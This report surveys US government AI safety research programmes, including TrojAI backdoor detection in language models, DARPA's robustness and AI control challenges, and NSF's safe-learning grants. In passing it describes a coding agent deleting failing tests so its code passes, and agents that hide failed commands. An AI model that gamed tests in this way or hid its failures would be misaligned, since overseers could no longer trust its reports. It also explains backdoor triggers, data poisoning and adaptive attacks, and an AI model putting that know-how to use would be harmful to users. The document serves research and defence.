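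Detectors may also miss trojans that work only some of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to work every time. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute collected language models whose triggers were too unreliable for the official test, then ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on that test. Some did much worse on these models, and the weakest result was close to guessing. In an earlier test with question-answering models, however, unreliable triggers lowered the detectors' AUC by a median of less than 0.05. The language-model result is more worrying for current systems, but it comes from only 12 models with unreliable triggers.

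The teams also tried to remove trojans, since throwing away an expensive model may be impractical. NIST measured their success with a score called fidelity:

fidelity = (fall in trigger's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy after repair ÷ accuracy before repair)

Suppose a trigger worked every time before the repair and 20 percent of the time after it, while the model's accuracy on normal inputs fell from 90 to 81 percent. The fidelity would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. For clean models, NIST counted only the fraction of the original accuracy that remained.

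One SRI method for image classifiers compared a model's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on up to 300 clean pictures, and corrected anything suspicious. It achieved a fidelity of 0.97. Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the leaderboard in late December 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52, and triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time after the repair. Reese and colleagues warned that even a successful repair doesn't prove that a model is clean.

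They called large language models an unsolved security challenge and said traditional detection methods were obsolete for them. This judgement is harsher than the perfect scores suggest, but probably a better guide to current models. The testers used simple triggers in models far smaller than the strongest commercial ones, and didn't test agents that act through software tools. An attacker could use an idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which would give defenders far more possibilities to search.

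IARPA staff, testers and performers wrote the final report together, so the performers' accounts of their own methods need more caution than NIST's test scores. The programme manager had also made large claims for TrojAI before it ended (AFCEA, *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*). But the report's many negative findings make it more credible, and the testers published a large share of the models, so other researchers can check some of the results.

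### Why most alarms could be false

About half of the models in TrojAI's tests had trojans, which made the tests easier than real inspections in one important way. Nobody knows how common trojans are among the models that agencies use, but they are probably much rarer.

Suppose an agency checks 10,000 models and 1 percent of them carry a trojan. Its detector catches 90 percent of infected models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones.

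| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models, about 8 percent, are infected. If half of the models had carried trojans, as in TrojAI, 90 percent of those flagged by the same detector would have been infected.

The agency could still use the detector to decide which models to examine more closely. Only about 0.1 percent of the models it doesn't flag are infected, compared with 1 percent of all the models. But for even half of the alarms to be correct, the agency would need to cut the false alarm rate from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent without missing any more trojans.

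A second detector of the same quality could help. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 45 percent of the models that both flagged would be infected. The test teams found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. However, some false alarms have causes that could mislead both detectors.

One of these causes is what the TrojAI teams called a natural trojan. A model whose training images show cows mostly in fields may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. A detector can flag this weakness as a trojan even though nobody planted it, and an attacker might be able to exploit it. The alarm is still useful to someone deciding whether to use the model, but it is misleading to someone trying to find out whether a supplier has sabotaged it.

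### GARD: defences against deceptive inputs

An attacker can sometimes fool a model without tampering with it. An adversarial example is a picture or other input with a small change that causes a normally trained model to get it wrong. DARPA (2019) described a stop sign that researchers had altered so that a driving system read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A trojan could have the same effect, but an adversarial example exploits a weakness that training left by accident.

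DARPA announced its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in February 2019. Existing defences mostly protected against particular known attacks, and new attacks kept defeating them, so DARPA wanted defences that would work against a wider range. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, named Hava Siegelmann as programme manager and planned several awards in the first of two research areas. Intel led one team with Georgia Tech, in what it described as a four-year, multimillion-dollar project.

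The clearest public results are tools for testing defences. GARD researchers built Armory, a testbed for running defences against known attacks and repeating the tests under different conditions. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD researchers improved. DARPA (2021) said the library covered attacks that fool a model, corrupt its training, copy it or extract information about its training data.

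By March 2024, DARPA had handed defences from GARD to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The work then had a user inside the Defense Department, which many research projects lack. But the handover doesn't show that the defences stop attacks on real military equipment, and a year later DARPA said the risks to such equipment were still largely unknown.

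### SABER: attacking military AI in realistic conditions

DARPA created Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to study those risks. Researchers had shown that they could poison a model's training data, steal a model or fool it with a printed patch. But DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that they had mostly done so under controlled laboratory conditions. A patch that works on a clear photograph might fail when a moving drone films it through dust from an unexpected angle.

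The organisations DARPA funds under SABER are to form a red team for the military's AI systems. DARPA's *SABER* page says this team will test autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA also wants the Defense Department to be able to repeat the process on other systems after the programme ends.

Army Lieutenant Colonel Bastian, the programme's manager, presented *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* to possible applicants on 12 March 2025 (Bastian, 2025). Teams in GARD and TrojAI developed competing methods, but SABER combines the chosen teams into one. A company skilled at breaking into computers could therefore work with another that makes physical objects to fool cameras.

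DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names two test vehicles, an off-road vehicle with colour cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team must consider several sensors at once, because a sticker that fools a colour camera may have no effect on lidar. DARPA also plans to give the team different amounts of information about the systems to find out how much an enemy would need to know.

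DARPA has published no results from SABER. If the findings stay secret for security reasons, companies that use similar cameras and models in civilian vehicles may not learn from them.

### AIQ and CLARA: stronger assurance than testing

Even a thorough red team can't try everything. If an AI system passes 300 randomly chosen tests without failing, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it will fail less than about 1 percent of the time on similar tasks. The tests provide little evidence of how it will behave in different conditions, and conditions are likely to change in a war.

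In May 2024, DARPA announced Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), a programme to find out whether mathematics, combined with better measurement, can provide a way to guarantee what an AI system can do, or when and why it will fail (DARPA, 2024). DARPA wrote in its call for proposals that no such method then existed.

The programme has two kinds of team, one that develops the theory and one that tests it on AI models at scale, according to the New Jersey Institute of Technology's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*. A theorist might prove that a model's error rate stays below a certain limit if new data differ from the training data by no more than a stated amount. Because a theorem would be of little use to the military if no real model met its conditions, the testers would then check whether real models meet them and stay below the limit.

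In December 2025, the software company Kitware announced a $3.7 million contract to test the AIQ programme's work and develop an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET (Kitware, *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, 2025). This is the only AIQ award whose value is public, so the programme's total cost is unclear.

Patrick Shafto, who manages AIQ, reviewed its first year at a machine-learning conference in 2026. In *Combining theory and benchmarks*, he wrote that there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". He said he would describe promising approaches, but that does not show that DARPA's idea works. It may not work for large language models, because a guarantee applies only to specified tasks and conditions, and users can ask these models to do almost anything.

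CLARA, a newer DARPA programme, aims to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, in which a program draws conclusions from explicit rules, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. For example, a machine-learning model might identify objects in a picture while a separate set of rules determines what a vehicle may do near them. An inspector could check the rules more easily than the model's weights, but if the model mistook a person for a tree, the vehicle could still act wrongly while following the rules. DARPA wants participants to produce open-source software, so outsiders should be able to test whether the combination helps.

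### BENGAL: language models for intelligence analysts

IARPA published its call for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), a programme on language models, in November 2023 and planned to begin in 2024. IARPA's director, Rick Muller, said at a 2024 conference that the agency had chosen the performers, MeriTalk reported. But IARPA's *BENGAL* page now describes a two-year programme that began in 2026. It lists Carnegie Mellon University, Columbia University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California as the main performers. Los Alamos National Laboratory will test their work.

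The programme covers three problems:

- **Hallucination.** A language model may state something false with confidence. An agency could reduce the problem by allowing a model only to repeat trusted documents, but then it couldn't draw the reasonable conclusions that analysts need. IARPA wants to prevent the false statements and keep the good inferences.
- **Leaks of sensitive information.** Someone might ask a series of harmless questions whose answers together reveal a secret. IARPA wants ways to notice this, and to make a model "unlearn" particular information. In its 2023 draft, it ruled out simply filtering what the model says. Researchers have to use simulated secrets, because they can't have access to classified material.
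- **Unreliable sources.** An enemy may publish false reports in the hope that a model will learn from them or summarise them. IARPA wants tools that judge how far to trust a source and can still extract accurate information from a biased one.

BENGAL originally had a fourth topic, which IARPA listed first. In its information sheet, *BENGAL* (2023), IARPA asked for ways to detect bias in language models and to use the models to produce different points of view. MeriTalk still reported this topic after IARPA had chosen the performers. The current page omits the topic and a statement that the intelligence agencies' applications must avoid "unwarranted biases and toxic outputs", although "Bias" remains in the programme's name.

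IARPA has given no public reason for the change. The change fits the Trump administration's wider removal of fairness from federal AI research, but there is no direct evidence that anyone ordered it. The original topic also went beyond fairness between groups of people to include cultural and ideological bias, outdated information and analysts' own blind spots. This work had a clear intelligence purpose, because an analyst who sees only one interpretation of a foreign government's behaviour may make a serious mistake.

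*CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026) describes the first results, which come from a project led by Columbia with researchers at the University of Illinois. The researchers ask a model the same question at different "temperatures", a setting that controls how random its answers are, and compare the answers. An answer that stays the same is more likely to reflect knowledge than a lucky guess. But a model can repeat a false answer at every temperature, and the researchers said no current method could detect this. They also found that models were more likely to agree with earlier statements in a conversation when these seemed to come from a person, and are trying to reduce errors by attributing the statements to AI agents.

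IARPA's BENGAL and another DARPA programme also helped fund *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. TrojAI's testers had tried the technique on trojans but had trouble isolating the features responsible.

### Which programmes survived the change of president

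| Programme | Public dates | Known funding | Position under Trump's second administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GARD | Announced 2019; defences handed over by March 2024 | "Multimillion-dollar" project for Intel and Georgia Tech | Main handover complete before it began |
| TrojAI | Research from 2020; last test sets from December 2024 | No total found | Finished; final report published January 2026 |
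| AIQ | Announced May 2024 | $3.7 million for Kitware | Continued |
| SABER | Call for proposals March 2025 | No total found | Started |
| BENGAL | Call November 2023; research from 2026 | No total found | Started late, without its topic on bias |

No public record shows the second Trump administration cancelling any of these five programmes. GARD and TrojAI were largely finished before Trump returned to office. DARPA continued AIQ and requested proposals for SABER less than two months after he took office, so officials had probably planned SABER under Biden.

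Military and intelligence agencies have a reason to study unreliable AI whichever party is in power, because they may have to depend on it in a war. DARPA and IARPA could fund this work without calling it AI safety. BENGAL suggests, however, that a topic can be dropped even when it would help intelligence analysts. Five programmes are too few to show that defence funding is always more stable than civilian funding.

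The agencies' missions also limit what they study. All five programmes deal with systems that an enemy could attack or that might fail their own users. None focuses on harm to people who are subject to an AI system's decisions but don't use it, such as loan applicants wrongly rejected by a bank. Some of the methods could still help those people, because a tool that finds a natural trojan in a military model might also find one in a bank's model.

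Another problem is that programmes have fixed end dates. TrojAI finished just as companies were starting to sell AI agents, and its teams had barely begun to study trojans in large language models. Reese and colleagues wrote that the programme felt as if it was ending too soon, though they expected other DARPA and IARPA programmes to continue the work. AI Forge, whose subjects include robustness, is an obvious candidate.

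## AI Forge, the joint programme on interpretability, control and robustness

AI Forge pays university teams for one-year research projects and aims to give them computing power and models from the leading AI companies. DARPA runs it with NSF, in collaboration with CAISI, to carry out the Action Plan's recommendation on interpretability, control and robustness. Its first call for projects closed in summer 2026, but by early December there was no public sign that any team had received an award.

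### From one sentence to a programme

The White House described the programme in one sentence of its July 2025 AI Action Plan and left DARPA to decide which problems it should solve. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop where eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials agreed on a list of problems. DARPA staff also talked to people who had helped write the Action Plan. DARPA does not mention any university researchers among the participants, although universities were going to do the work.

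On 1 June DARPA published the list as a report with 15 research challenges, five in each subject. The same day it asked universities what they could contribute, in a request that offered no money (*AI Forge Program*, 2026). Each university could send one reply of up to eight pages, approved by a senior official, within three weeks. The university had to rank the three subjects by interest and say whether it could do classified research and whether it had ever signed a government-related subcontract within 30 days. DARPA planned to show the replies to AI companies that joined the programme. It says it received nearly 130.

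At a conference that August, the programme's manager explained the reasoning behind it in *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026). He argued that companies have enormous computing power but research a narrow range of topics, while universities have broad interests but little computing power. He did not expect the market to fill this gap, a view that is more convincing for a problem such as a captured drone in a group than for the hijacking of commercial email assistants.

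DARPA also has a purpose besides safety. It hypothesises that shared early research will lead companies and federal agencies to adopt new AI faster.

### Interpretability

DARPA wants explanations that operators can use to anticipate failures and decide when to step in.

Its first challenge is to make causal explanation work on large models. In the earlier satellite example, the model might still label the photograph "military convoy" after a researcher switches off the part of the network that responds to shadows. That result is hard to interpret because another part may have taken over. The researcher could switch off parts in pairs, but a model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs to test. DARPA also wants to know how these mechanisms behave under stress and whether they change while a system is running. A useful explanation would let the researcher predict what the model will do with new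 photographs, such as ones taken at noon, when shadows are short.

The second challenge concerns failures that appear only after many steps, in systems whose inner workings investigators can't see. For example, an agent ordering fuel for a base might mistake gallons for litres at step 12, save the wrong figure in its notes and order far too little at step 180. Investigators could restart the task from different points in the record. If the agent fails as often from step 100 as from step 179, it had probably made the mistake by step 100. By halving the range each time, they could find one faulty step among 200 in about eight rounds.

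In real cases, agents behave partly at random, so each round might need dozens of restarts. This kind of search also works poorly if the agent's behaviour drifted gradually, or if two steps caused the failure only in combination. Investigators may not be able to recreate what other people or systems were doing at the time. DARPA therefore wants tools that monitor a system continuously and keep a verifiable record, so that operators can work out afterwards what went wrong and who was responsible.

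Experts can't examine every decision by hand, so DARPA's third challenge is to automate explanations and adapt them to different users. An engineer may need to know which part of the model failed, while a commander may only need to know whether to trust its answer. These explanations could be fluent but false. Suppose a model marks a ship as suspicious, and the software explains that the ship had turned off its tracking signal. A tester could change only the record of the signal and run the model again. If the model still marks the ship as suspicious, the signal can't have been the whole reason. Checking every explanation this way would take a lot of work, and one that passes might still leave out a second cause. But unchecked explanations could lead people to trust a system more even though it is no more reliable.

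The fourth challenge is to explain agents as whole systems, including how they form goals, make plans, use tools and update their memories. DARPA wants to reconstruct an agent's internal state and make its plans visible. It suggests looking for behavioural "fingerprints" that identify common failures or connect them to a particular part of training. For instance, if agents trained with one reward all hide failed commands while agents trained with another report them, the reward is a likely cause.

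The last challenge in this group is to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than the people judging them. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a hypothesis about a new material may take years to test. DARPA proposes combining expert opinions with AI judges, then testing whether the judges are reliable. If three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is no better than one judge. Three copies of the same model would probably be closer to the second case.

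### Control

The five control challenges cover the whole life of an AI system, from training to use. In general terms, DARPA asks:

- **Steerability:** How can a model keep following its operators' intentions when its goals or circumstances change?
- **Provenance:** How can an operator know where each part of a system came from and what has changed since the last version?
- **Containment:** How can operators limit what an agent can do and still get useful work from it?
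- **Intervention:** How can they correct an agent while it is working?
- **Predictive evaluation:** How can tests predict an agent's performance in real use?

DARPA says this research should also lay the groundwork for human control of future, more capable systems. Unlike the Action Plan, DARPA explicitly mentions the case in which an agent's learned goals differ from what its operators want.

### Adversarial robustness

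The first robustness challenge is poisoned training data. Developers train large models on so much internet data that DARPA thinks they probably can't guarantee its integrity. It also warns that the number of doctored files an attacker needs may stay constant as the data set grows. If 200 files are enough, they would make up 0.02 percent of a million files but only 0.00002 percent of a billion. Adding clean data would then make the doctored files harder to find without making them less effective.

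IARPA's TrojAI looked for hidden behaviour in finished models. DARPA wants teams to do this too, and to develop training methods that limit the damage from doctored training files when nobody can find them. One way to set a mathematical limit is to divide the data into 100 groups, train a separate model on each and let the models vote. Each doctored file can then affect only one vote. If 70 models see a stop sign and 30 see a speed limit sign, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 20 groups to force even a tie. But each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, so together they may perform much worse than one model trained on everything. DARPA also tells researchers to state exactly which attacks their defences cover, since a defence against crude contamination may not stop someone who has carefully designed each file.

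The second problem is attackers who learn from a system's responses. The AI Safety Institute had already found in its hijacking study that attacks written for a particular model worked far more often than existing attacks. DARPA expects attackers to automate the process, with AI systems trying thousands of attacks a second.

If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an attacker making 1,000 attempts a second will get through in about ten seconds on average. Limiting the attacker to one attempt a minute would raise this to about a week, but an attacker could get around the limit by using many accounts, and could improve its chances by learning from each refusal. DARPA therefore wants defences that recognise probing, estimate what the attacker knows and wants, and respond according to the risk. The defences should make attacks harder without making the system unusable for the people who depend on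 it.

When several agents work together, an enemy that takes over one of them can use it to deceive the others. DARPA wants ways for a group to keep working when it can't trust every member. Suppose eleven drones report a vehicle's distance and the group uses the middle value. Up to five drones can send false reports, and the result will still fall within the range of the remaining reports. This guarantee is useful for a single number, but agents also exchange plans and arguments, which have no middle value. If all the agents run on the same model, an attack that works on one may also work on the rest.

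DARPA's fourth robustness challenge is to protect systems that keep learning while in use. An enemy could feed such a system misleading data slowly enough to avoid detection. If an alarm goes off only when some measure of the system's behaviour changes by more than 1 percent in a day, an attacker could raise that measure by 0.5 percent a day for 100 days, or about 65 percent in total, without setting off the alarm. A tighter limit would also stop the system from adapting to real changes, such as new enemy equipment. DARPA wants to distinguish real changes from attacks and to remove the effects of bad data without retraining the whole model.

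This challenge depends on DARPA's contestable claim that the military benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, because periodic retraining is often too slow in a changing conflict. For some systems, it might be safer to retrain less often and test each version before using it. Researchers can compare the two approaches, but DARPA has framed the challenge around making continual learning secure.

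Finally, DARPA wants benchmarks that officials can rely on when they decide whether to approve a system. It asks for agreed categories of attack, common measures and realistic assumptions about the attacker. But a robustness score depends on who is attacking. A fixed list of attacks gives repeatable results but soon goes out of date, while a skilled human team can adapt but may get different results each time. Testers could make results more comparable by giving every attacker equal attempts, computing power and information about the system. Even then, a good score would show only that the system resisted attackers with those resources.

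### How the forum works

DARPA and NSF co-lead the programme's Governing Council, with DARPA as the lead agency. According to Marge, two boards advise it, one representing frontier AI companies and the other national security agencies. The agencies supply military problems, and the companies supply computing power and credits for using their models. In return, the companies get intellectual property, early versions of software, contact with potential recruits and DARPA's help getting security clearances for their facilities.

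Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the calls for projects and the contracts. The process, set out in GovSignals' *About AI Forge* on the site that the company runs for the programme, works as follows:

1. A university submits a proposal of up to five pages on one challenge.
2. The Governing Council chooses which teams will present their ideas at a Pitch Day.
3. After the presentations, the council selects the winners.
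4. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
5. The team works for 12 months and demonstrates its results to the council.

Each university can submit only one proposal per call. This keeps the number of proposals manageable, but a university with several strong AI groups has to choose between them before DARPA sees any of their ideas. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project.

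Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can take part if the government approves them before the pitch stage. National laboratories can't take part, even though CAISI already works with some of them on testing.

Under the intellectual property rules, teams should release their results with a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. DARPA told universities that would not share their work not to take part. Competing companies could therefore all add the same team's defence to their products.

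### What the projects might cost

DARPA has not announced a total budget. At its advertised range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, funding one project for each of the 15 challenges would cost about $11 million to $45 million. The real figure could be outside that range, because DARPA said that some projects might cost more than $3 million and that it expected only "several" awards a year.

The first call had a lower limit of $1.5 million, apparently for each project, according to GovSignals. Fifteen projects at that limit would cost $22.5 million, more than twice what Congress allowed for CAISI in fiscal year 2026. The limit covers salaries, student stipends, tuition, travel and university overheads. Teams estimate their cloud computing costs separately, with no fixed ceiling, so a project that uses a frontier model heavily could receive support worth much more than its cash award.

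### The first call and the second report

The forum opened on schedule in summer 2026. By late August, the DARPA programme's first call had closed, and GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The lack of active projects may only mean that the council was still choosing winners or that Riverside Research was still negotiating contracts.

DARPA had promised to update the list of challenges every six months, and the first update came slightly early. By late November, GovSignals had posted a second report, with nine challenges instead of 15 and a fourth subject, AI assurance. The table compares the two lists.

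| Subject | June 2026 | By late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causal explanation; failures over long tasks; automated explanation; agents; evaluating AI for science | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
| Control | Steerability; provenance; containment; intervention; predictive evaluation | Keeping agents within authorised limits; steerability under changing conditions; control of autonomous research |
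| Adversarial robustness | Poisoned data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; continual learning; benchmarks | Adaptive attackers; keeping AI secure and available through compromise and disruption |
| Assurance | Not a separate subject | Verifying science beyond human expertise; justifying trust in a system over time |

The main addition is control of AI systems that do research on their own. In June, DARPA mentioned controlling rogue AI scientists only as one use for containment. Evaluating scientific work has moved from interpretability to assurance, where it fits better. Poisoned training data, groups of agents and automated explanations no longer have their own headings, though DARPA may have included them in the broader challenges.

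Frequent updates help DARPA keep up with the technology, but they could make it hard to build on earlier work. A university can revise and resubmit an unsuccessful idea only if it fits the new challenges. By the time the first 12-month projects finish, DARPA will probably have revised the list at least twice. The date of the next call was also unclear in late November, when the front page still gave 23 October as the date for DARPA's partners to publish the next schedule.

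### Better access, military questions

The programme's most valuable offer to universities is probably access to frontier models. A team that can test only small models may develop a method that fails on the large ones people use, as happened with weight analysis in TrojAI. AI Forge could let researchers discover such failures much earlier, and the open licences would let others check their work.

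How much it helps will depend on the kind of access. Model credits normally pay for querying a model. That is enough to study failures over long tasks or attacks through conversation, but to explain what causes a model's behaviour, researchers need to see and change its internal activity. DARPA's first report promised access to frontier models and computing power but did not mention weights. If companies don't share their weights, interpretability teams may have to use open-weight models and hope that their methods also work on the companies' models.

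The drawback of AI Forge is that military needs and AI companies shape the research questions, whereas researchers largely choose the questions in an ordinary NSF grant. When NSF announced the programme, its assistant director Erwin Gianchandani said that combining the companies' advances, university talent and the intelligence agencies' uses for AI would benefit national security and "ultimately, all Americans".

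He is probably right about some of the methods. A hospital could use a better way to trace an agent's mistake, and a bank could use a defence against poisoned data. But none of the 15 original challenges covers how a patient can contest an AI system's decision or whether a model makes more mistakes about some groups than others. The other DARPA and IARPA programmes have much the same gap. Another problem is that the companies help set the research agenda for benchmarks that could later influence whether the government buys their products.

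There is also a good argument for studying military uses directly. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment and national security, says that frontier models could transform intelligence analysis and military planning, and that China's armed forces are looking to integrate language models into their command systems. If armed forces are going to use these models anyway, someone needs to study how the models fail under attack and time pressure, conditions that civilian tests may not include.

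## National Science Foundation grants for safe and trustworthy AI, and their disruption in 2025

Before AI Forge, NSF funded AI safety research through ordinary university grants. It took proposals for its main programme for this work, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), in 2023 and 2024, then archived the programme without naming a successor. In spring 2025 the agency cancelled more than 1,700 grants, mostly in education and social science. Its newest AI programmes mainly fund computing power and the use of AI in other sciences.

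### How NSF chooses projects

NSF publishes a call for proposals with a deadline. A programme officer, usually with three to ten outside experts, reviews each proposal for whether the work could advance knowledge and whether it could benefit society. The officer weighs the experts' advice and recommends to a more senior official which proposals to fund. NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months.

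Grant recipients typically get funding for several years and report on their progress once a year. This suits questions that may take a long time to answer, but cancelling a grant partway through can leave the project unfinished and a student without a salary.

### What SLES asked for

A learning-enabled system has a part that learned its behaviour from data, such as the software that recognises pedestrians for a self-driving car. Under NSF's 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, such a system is safe if "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" once people are using it.

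Those behaviours include obvious failures, such as crashes and wrong predictions, and silent ones. A model that reads X-rays might report 99 percent confidence in its answers on images from an unfamiliar machine, yet get a third of them wrong. NSF also listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", which covers a coding agent that deletes failing tests so that its code passes. The AI Action Plan barely mentioned this concern two years later.

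Every proposal had to do six things. Suppose a team wanted to study a warehouse robot:

- **Describe the parts that learn, and why they suit the job.** The robot might use a neural network to find people in camera images.
- **Say in plain English what safety means for the whole system.** The robot must not come within half a metre of a person while moving.
- **Explain why that matters.** A collision could injure someone.
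- **List the conditions under which the promise holds.** The lights are on, and people walk and don't run.
- **Offer a method, at least partly supported by software, for finding out how far the system keeps the promise.**
- **Check the method.** The team would use rigorous simulations, prototypes and a real robot, which could be a small one.

NSF ruled out projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. It also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, the main subject of DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI.

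### Public and private money

NSF planned to spend $20 million on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES), half in each of two years, and expected to make about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Larger ones could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real system.

Some of the programme's money was private. NSF ran it with the foundation Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that works on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, a quarter of its planned funding.

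NSF ran the peer review and made the funding decisions itself, which limited the private funders' ability to steer public research towards their own concerns. The funders could watch the process and read anonymous reviews, but their employees could not take part in any proposal. The funders had more influence over the subject, since NSF described the programme as building on the three organisations' joint goals.

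### The funded projects

NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects in the first round, in 2023. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said in the announcement that the agency considered safety "paramount to the responsible expansion and evolution of AI".

Most of the projects were about machines that act in the physical world. Princeton researchers planned a supervisor that would watch a robot or self-driving car and step in when necessary. A University of Virginia team planned to test driving software in rare but realistic situations, find the ones that made it fail, and use them to improve it. Only two of the 11 summaries are mainly about AI that generates text or other sequences. They describe a Harvard project on mathematical assurances for systems like ChatGPT, and a project by UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking and enforcing limits on what such systems produce.

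A University of Pennsylvania project on "conformal" reinforcement learning involves one of the more useful mathematical ideas in this field. Conformal methods turn a record of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose the warehouse robot has estimated its distance from a person 99 times, and engineers have measured the true distance each time. They sort the errors from smallest to largest. If the next estimate comes from the same conditions, the chance that its error is no larger than the *k*th smallest is at least

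k / (n + 1),

where *n* is the number of past estimates. With 99 estimates, the 95th smallest error gives a limit that holds at least 95 percent of the time. If that error is 20 centimetres, the robot can keep an extra 20 centimetres away from people.

Engineers don't need to understand the neural network to use this method. But the guarantee depends on the new conditions matching the old ones. If the warehouse fills with smoke, the errors could be much larger, and the formula would not account for the change.

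A second Pennsylvania project, with the University of California, Berkeley, deals with this problem more directly. Engineers design a system using what they know before its release, but once in use it encounters things they didn't expect. According to the GRASP Laboratory, the university's robotics centre, Nikolai Matni and George Pappas planned a feedback loop between that early design and how the system adapts in use.

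The University of Nebraska and Augusta University planned to use small self-driving cars to test their methods for assessing safety. Augusta University's share of the funding, under the title *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, is $270,913 for three years ending on 30 November 2026.

Funding for a University of Wisconsin project on detecting unfamiliar data probably helped support *HaloScope* (2024), a method for detecting false statements by language models. The paper acknowledges two NSF awards to a researcher named Li but doesn't mention SLES. Training a program to detect false statements usually requires people to label many answers as true or false. HaloScope instead starts with unlabelled answers from ordinary use, estimates which are false from patterns in the model's internal representations, and trains a second program on those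 estimates. The researchers reported better results than earlier methods on several sets of questions. They left for later work the case where new questions differ from those used in training, which is the kind of problem SLES was supposed to address.

NSF made more awards after the second deadline, in January 2024. One of them funds a project, described in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, that combines two ways of learning. A system can learn how its surroundings respond and plan accordingly, or it can learn directly which actions work.

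### What the grantees wanted next

On 26 February 2025, SLES researchers met other specialists at the University of Pennsylvania to discuss what should follow. They identified three kinds of safety, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). A system can be safe in what it does (a drone never hits the ceiling), against attackers, or from the point of view of the people who deal with it. The third kind is the least familiar to engineers. The participants thought a model that gives the right answer for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe.

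They acknowledged the limits of their own methods. Formal verification, which proves that a system obeys a rule, gives the strongest assurance but doesn't work well on large models. Statistical guarantees are easier to obtain, but they can miss rare events and become unreliable when conditions change. Designing for the worst case might also make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe, like a car that brakes hard at every shadow.

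The participants wanted more research on groups of agents, on using interpretability to build defences, and on attacks against robots and against AI agents that use software tools. SLES had excluded attacks, so a programme on these topics would have been wider. They also wanted specialists in language models and machine-learning theory to join the control engineers who had won most of the SLES grants.

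They argued that safety needs public funding because companies find it hard to make money from it and so give it a lower priority. The White House used the same reasoning two months later when it asked for comments on the national research plan.

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now describes the programme as archived and lists no new call for proposals. AI Forge covers some of what workshop participants wanted, but in shorter projects.

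### The AI institutes and the research resource

NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI, about 70 times the yearly budget of SLES. That total includes the use of AI in other sciences and studies of AI's economic effects, so it is a poor measure of spending on safety.

Part of NSF's AI funding goes to the National AI Research Institutes, each of which brings several universities together around one subject. The institute closest to this topic is the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society, led by the University of Maryland. NSF and NIST committed $20 million to it in 2023, as much as the entire planned budget for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) program.

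NSF also runs the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data, software and training. Biden's 2023 executive order required the agency to start it. The pilot could help academics who can't afford to study large models. In May 2024 NSF held a workshop on what a permanent version would need, and *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) covers models and testbeds as well as computing and data. But the shared computers aren't reserved for safety research, so their cost can't reasonably count as safety funding.

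### The terminations of 2025

On 18 April 2025, NSF published a new statement of priorities and began cancelling grants that didn't fit it. Between that day and 25 April it cancelled more than 1,000, according to a list that AIP obtained from the agency's union representative. The count includes separate grants to universities working on the same project. By 21 May, NSF's own list had 1,752 cancelled grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. Almost half of them, and 65 percent of the money, came from the directorate for science education.

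The $1.4 billion overstates the immediate loss, because universities had already spent part of it. Grant Witness, a volunteer project that tracks cancelled grants, counts only the unspent money. At the end of August 2025, it listed 1,552 cancelled NSF grants with about $860 million unspent, according to Physics Today. By June 2026, grants that were still cancelled had $762 million unspent. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) explains the method.

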